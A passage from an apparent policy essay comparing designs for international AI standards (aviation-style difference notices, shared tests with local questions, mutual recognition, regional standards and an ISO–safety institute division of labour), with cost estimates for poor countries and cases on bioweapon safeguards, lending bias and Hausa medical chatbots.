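HungaroControl (2023), Hungary's air traffic control provider, shows what such a notice looks like. Each entry names the provision, describes the difference and gives it a letter: A for a stricter rule, B for one that differs in kind and C for a weaker one. In one B entry, Hungary records that EU countries accept each other's aviation licences without further paperwork. An AI version could be equally brief. For example, Nigeria might write that it also requires a test in Hausa and mark the entry A.

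Many countries struggle to keep these lists. In slides, ICAO (2018) reported fewer than 50 responses to its letters about amendments, although it had more than 190 members, so it didn't know whether many states followed most of its standards on border formalities for passengers and cargo. Reporting may be better for standards more closely tied to safety. But in a resolution they proposed in 2022, the United States and Thailand noted that many members had trouble meeting their obligations and keeping up with frequent amendments. Rich countries find the paperwork hard too. ECAC's *Member States share EFOD experience to strengthen implementation* (2025) reports that officials from 15 European states attended a workshop on it that year.

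Flying is nevertheless very safe. Airlines made 38 million flights in 2025 and had four fatal accidents, according to ICAO. The notices explain little of this record, which is mostly due to aircraft makers, airlines and inspectors. A country must accept another's aircraft certificates only if they meet the international minimum, so it can turn away a plane that doesn't. It has no comparable way to turn away an AI model that its citizens can download.

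### A shared test with local questions

Countries can agree on how to test AI systems and leave the questions to each country. The common standard would set the number of questions, the scoring scale, the number of graders and the form of the report, with a separate score for each language. Local specialists would write the questions and decide which answers are correct. The Hausa study took roughly this approach, using a general scoring scale and Nigeria's own treatment guidelines. The World Internet Conference proposes to go further and build shared testing platforms, datasets and tools, which would help regulators who can't build their own.

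The main weakness is that scores from different countries aren't directly comparable. Two remedies are to include some questions that every country uses and to give the same test to local nurses. Suppose a chatbot scored 80% in Kenya, where nurses scored 78%, and 90% in France, where nurses scored 92%. The chatbot would be slightly better than the nurses in Kenya and slightly worse in France. That comparison is more useful to a health ministry than the raw scores.

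A government could also use its part of the test to enforce political opinions. A shared method can't prevent this, but it can require each country to publish sample questions and name the harm each one is meant to detect. Other countries could then ignore results they consider political and still use the rest.

### Mutual recognition and maps between frameworks

Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own rules but accepts certain tests from the others. To know which tests to accept, officials need a crosswalk, which shows which requirements in one framework match those in another. Faveri and colleagues report a lack of authoritative crosswalks for AI, so a company that has met one country's rules can't easily tell how much more it must do to meet another's.

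Several groups have started to draw such maps. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 950 governance documents by the risks, sectors and other subjects they cover. Partnership on AI's *Decoding AI Governance*, written with Microsoft, offers draft tools that arrange documents from broad declarations to detailed standards and trace which ones build on others. A Kenyan official could use these maps to find a subject with many laws and no technical standard, but not to decide whether a European test result is good enough for Kenya.

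People who map one set of AI rules onto another have to compare what each rule requires a company to do, because the same wording can mean different things. Matching phrases alone would, for example, wrongly pair "systemic risk" in EU law with the same phrase in India's guidelines.

Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, want the UN to provide templates for recognition agreements, along with a minimum standard for documenting and disclosing a system's risks. *Position* (2026) proposes a technical version, in which developers describe risks in a format that computers can read. A file might list the model's version, the languages tested and the failure rate in each. Country A's regulator could then apply its limit of 2 to the file, and Country B's regulator could apply its limit of 6. This would reduce the cost of divergence without requiring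 either country to change its limit.

Recognition requires trust in the other country's testers. International networks vouch for the laboratories and certifiers behind many ordinary products, but Faveri and colleagues say these networks would have to extend their work to AI. Without such checks, developers could take their models to the most lenient laboratory and use the result everywhere. Even an honest test may miss what matters locally, as it would if a chatbot for Hausa speakers were tested only in English.

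### Regional standards

Regional testing may be a good compromise when a country is too small to run its own tests and a global committee knows too little about local needs. *On the Optimal Allocation of Responsibilities* makes this point about the levels of government between town and nation, which may be able to adapt somewhat to local needs while still having the savings of a larger organisation. If a team of six testers cost $300,000 a year, five countries could share it for $60,000 each, and they would need to find six specialists between them instead of 30.

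Europe has gone furthest, with regional AI standards that can carry legal weight. South-East Asia has common guidance, but *Position* notes that it isn't binding and contains no enforceable technical requirements. A regional standard has little effect until member states write it into law or purchasing contracts.

A region is not always the right group of countries to share a standard. Nigeria, Niger and Ghana all have Hausa speakers, so they could share a language test that would be useless to some of their neighbours. The richest member may also dominate a regional body, as rich countries dominate a global one. Unless the regional standard replaces national rules, companies will have another set of rules to follow.

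### Slow bodies for settled questions, quick ones for new ones

Roberts and Ziosi propose to divide the work by how well people understand a problem. Bodies such as ISO would handle "trailing-edge" matters, on which experts largely agree, such as how a company should organise its risk management. Safety institutes and industry groups would handle "leading-edge" matters, such as how to test the newest models. For example, an ISO standard might require a developer to test for dangerous abilities, and a safety institute would publish the test and revise it as models changed.

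They considered two alternatives. Newer organisations could replace ISO, as the internet engineers' own group did when its standards won out over ISO's. But governments and certifiers already know how to use ISO standards, which helps put pressure on companies that would rather ignore them. Alternatively, ISO could use its faster procedures more often. These are still slow compared with AI development, and the lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get their way.

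The division depends on cooperation that hardly exists yet. Roberts and Ziosi found that standards bodies' relationships with safety institutes appeared weak. The division could also leave poor countries with less influence than they have now. They might win a clause in SC 42 requiring tests in the languages people speak, but an industry group could then publish a benchmark that covers seven languages and omits Hausa. To guard against this, they could insist that the standard accept any test that meets stated conditions, including a Nigerian one.

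Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, considers which governments' institutes should do this work. Fort rates three groupings:

| Who takes part | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
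| All members of SC 42, advised by the institutes | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for understanding how models work inside |

The ratings are Fort's judgements, and the models can operate side by side. Fort would have the Seoul signatories, ten rich countries and the EU, set the safety thresholds because governments with similar values can agree on how much risk to accept. That is reasonable if they set the thresholds only for themselves, but Fort also expects other countries to copy their standards and suggests submitting them to SC 42 later. Developing economies would then see the most disputed part of the standard when it was nearly finished. Inviting Kenya and a few other countries to help draft it would take little effort and make the result easier to defend.

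The plan has also become harder to carry out. Fort wanted governments to give their institutes a larger role in standards, but the United States has since told its centre to resist foreign regulation that burdens American companies, so other countries may not regard it as a neutral adviser. An agreement with China looks difficult too, although a common plan for responding to incidents would require less of either government than a shared threshold.

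### What each design asks of a poor country

None of these designs is free, and they call for different people:

| Design | Main cost | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Common core | Keeping national rules and notices up to date | An official who knows both the standard and national law, plus a scientist to defend any stricter rule |
| Shared test | Writing and grading questions in each language | Doctors or other specialists, and fluent speakers |
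| Recognition | Little to accept foreign results, much more to run an accredited laboratory | Someone who can judge a test report, or a full laboratory staff |
| Regional standard | A share of a joint team | One or two specialists on loan to the region |
| Division of labour | Following both ISO and the quicker institutions | A standards expert and an engineer who can take part in tests |

The work required for a shared test is the easiest to estimate. If a doctor needs 20 minutes to write each of 500 questions, a colleague needs five minutes to check each one, and two graders each spend five minutes on every answer, the first test in one language takes about 290 hours, or a little over seven weeks of one person's time. Testing other chatbots later with the same questions would take about 83 hours each.

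Accepting foreign test results is cheaper still, and it doesn't have to be mutual. Malawi could accept British tests for dangerous AI abilities without asking Britain to accept anything in return. Britain would accept a Malawian test only if it came from a laboratory that British officials trusted. Experience in aviation suggests that money alone won't create such a laboratory. After decades of common standards, countries average 69% in the UN aviation agency's audits of their safety oversight, and a shortage of qualified technical staff is among the main weaknesses.

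Outside help can cover some of the cost. The aviation proposal of 2022 called on states that could afford it to give others money and technical support, and *Position* recommends public infrastructure and ready-made examples of how to apply a standard. Oates, however, warned that local governments that depend heavily on grants tend to seek more money from higher levels of government instead of weighing the costs of their decisions. A testing unit that depends on foreign grants may similarly choose the tests its donors want, so a government should pay for at least a small permanent staff itself.

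### Biological weapons

Governments largely agree that AI models should not help with biological weapons, and the harm to other countries if they did could be enormous. By Oates's reasoning, governments should therefore use the same test and set the same limit. Camelli and de Mooij propose a global framework for evaluating frontier models, with common risk categories and disclosure rules, which the UN's scientific panel would help develop. They concede that testers would still depend on companies for access to the models.

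Safety institutes should write the tests, because several new models would be released before a standard that takes 18 to 36 months was ready. It would be a mistake for each country to write its own questions for these tests, since good questions may contain dangerous information. Poor countries could accept the results and provide a few trusted speakers of languages such as Hausa or Telugu to check whether the safeguards work in those languages. A country could add stricter rules, but letting it file a notice and do less than the standard requires, as aviation does, would defeat the purpose.

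### Biased lending

The harm from a biased lending program falls mostly on people in the country where the lender operates, and countries disagree about what is fair. If the program approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, the second rate is 75% of the first. That ratio would fail the American four-fifths rule of thumb but pass in a country that allowed any ratio above 70%. Applying the American rule in Britain may be illegal, so a common threshold could push lenders into breaking the law.

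A common core could require lenders to measure approval rates by group and give the results to the regulator. Each country would choose the groups and the acceptable gap between them. Recognition of other countries' test results is of limited use, because a test for racial bias in South Africa doesn't measure caste bias in India. A shared method would help more. Testers could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the surname, with local experts choosing the names. Lenders would then not have to record every borrower's caste, which could expose people to the discrimination the test is meant to prevent. A central bank would need a statistician and a few people who know which groups the surnames suggest.

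### Medical advice in Hausa

For medical advice in a local language, it would probably work best for countries to share a testing method, write local questions and recognise their neighbours' tests. Nigeria could write 500 questions in Hausa, with answers based on its own treatment guidelines. Doctors in Niger, where Hausa is also widely spoken, could then check those questions against their own guidelines and adapt the wording to local speech, instead of starting again.

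Rewriting 100 questions would take about 75 hours, compared with more than 200 for writing a new set. The developer could test the chatbot on both sets in a single session and send the results to both health ministries. Niger could still reject a chatbot that Nigeria had approved, because it failed the rewritten questions or because Niger had set a stricter limit.
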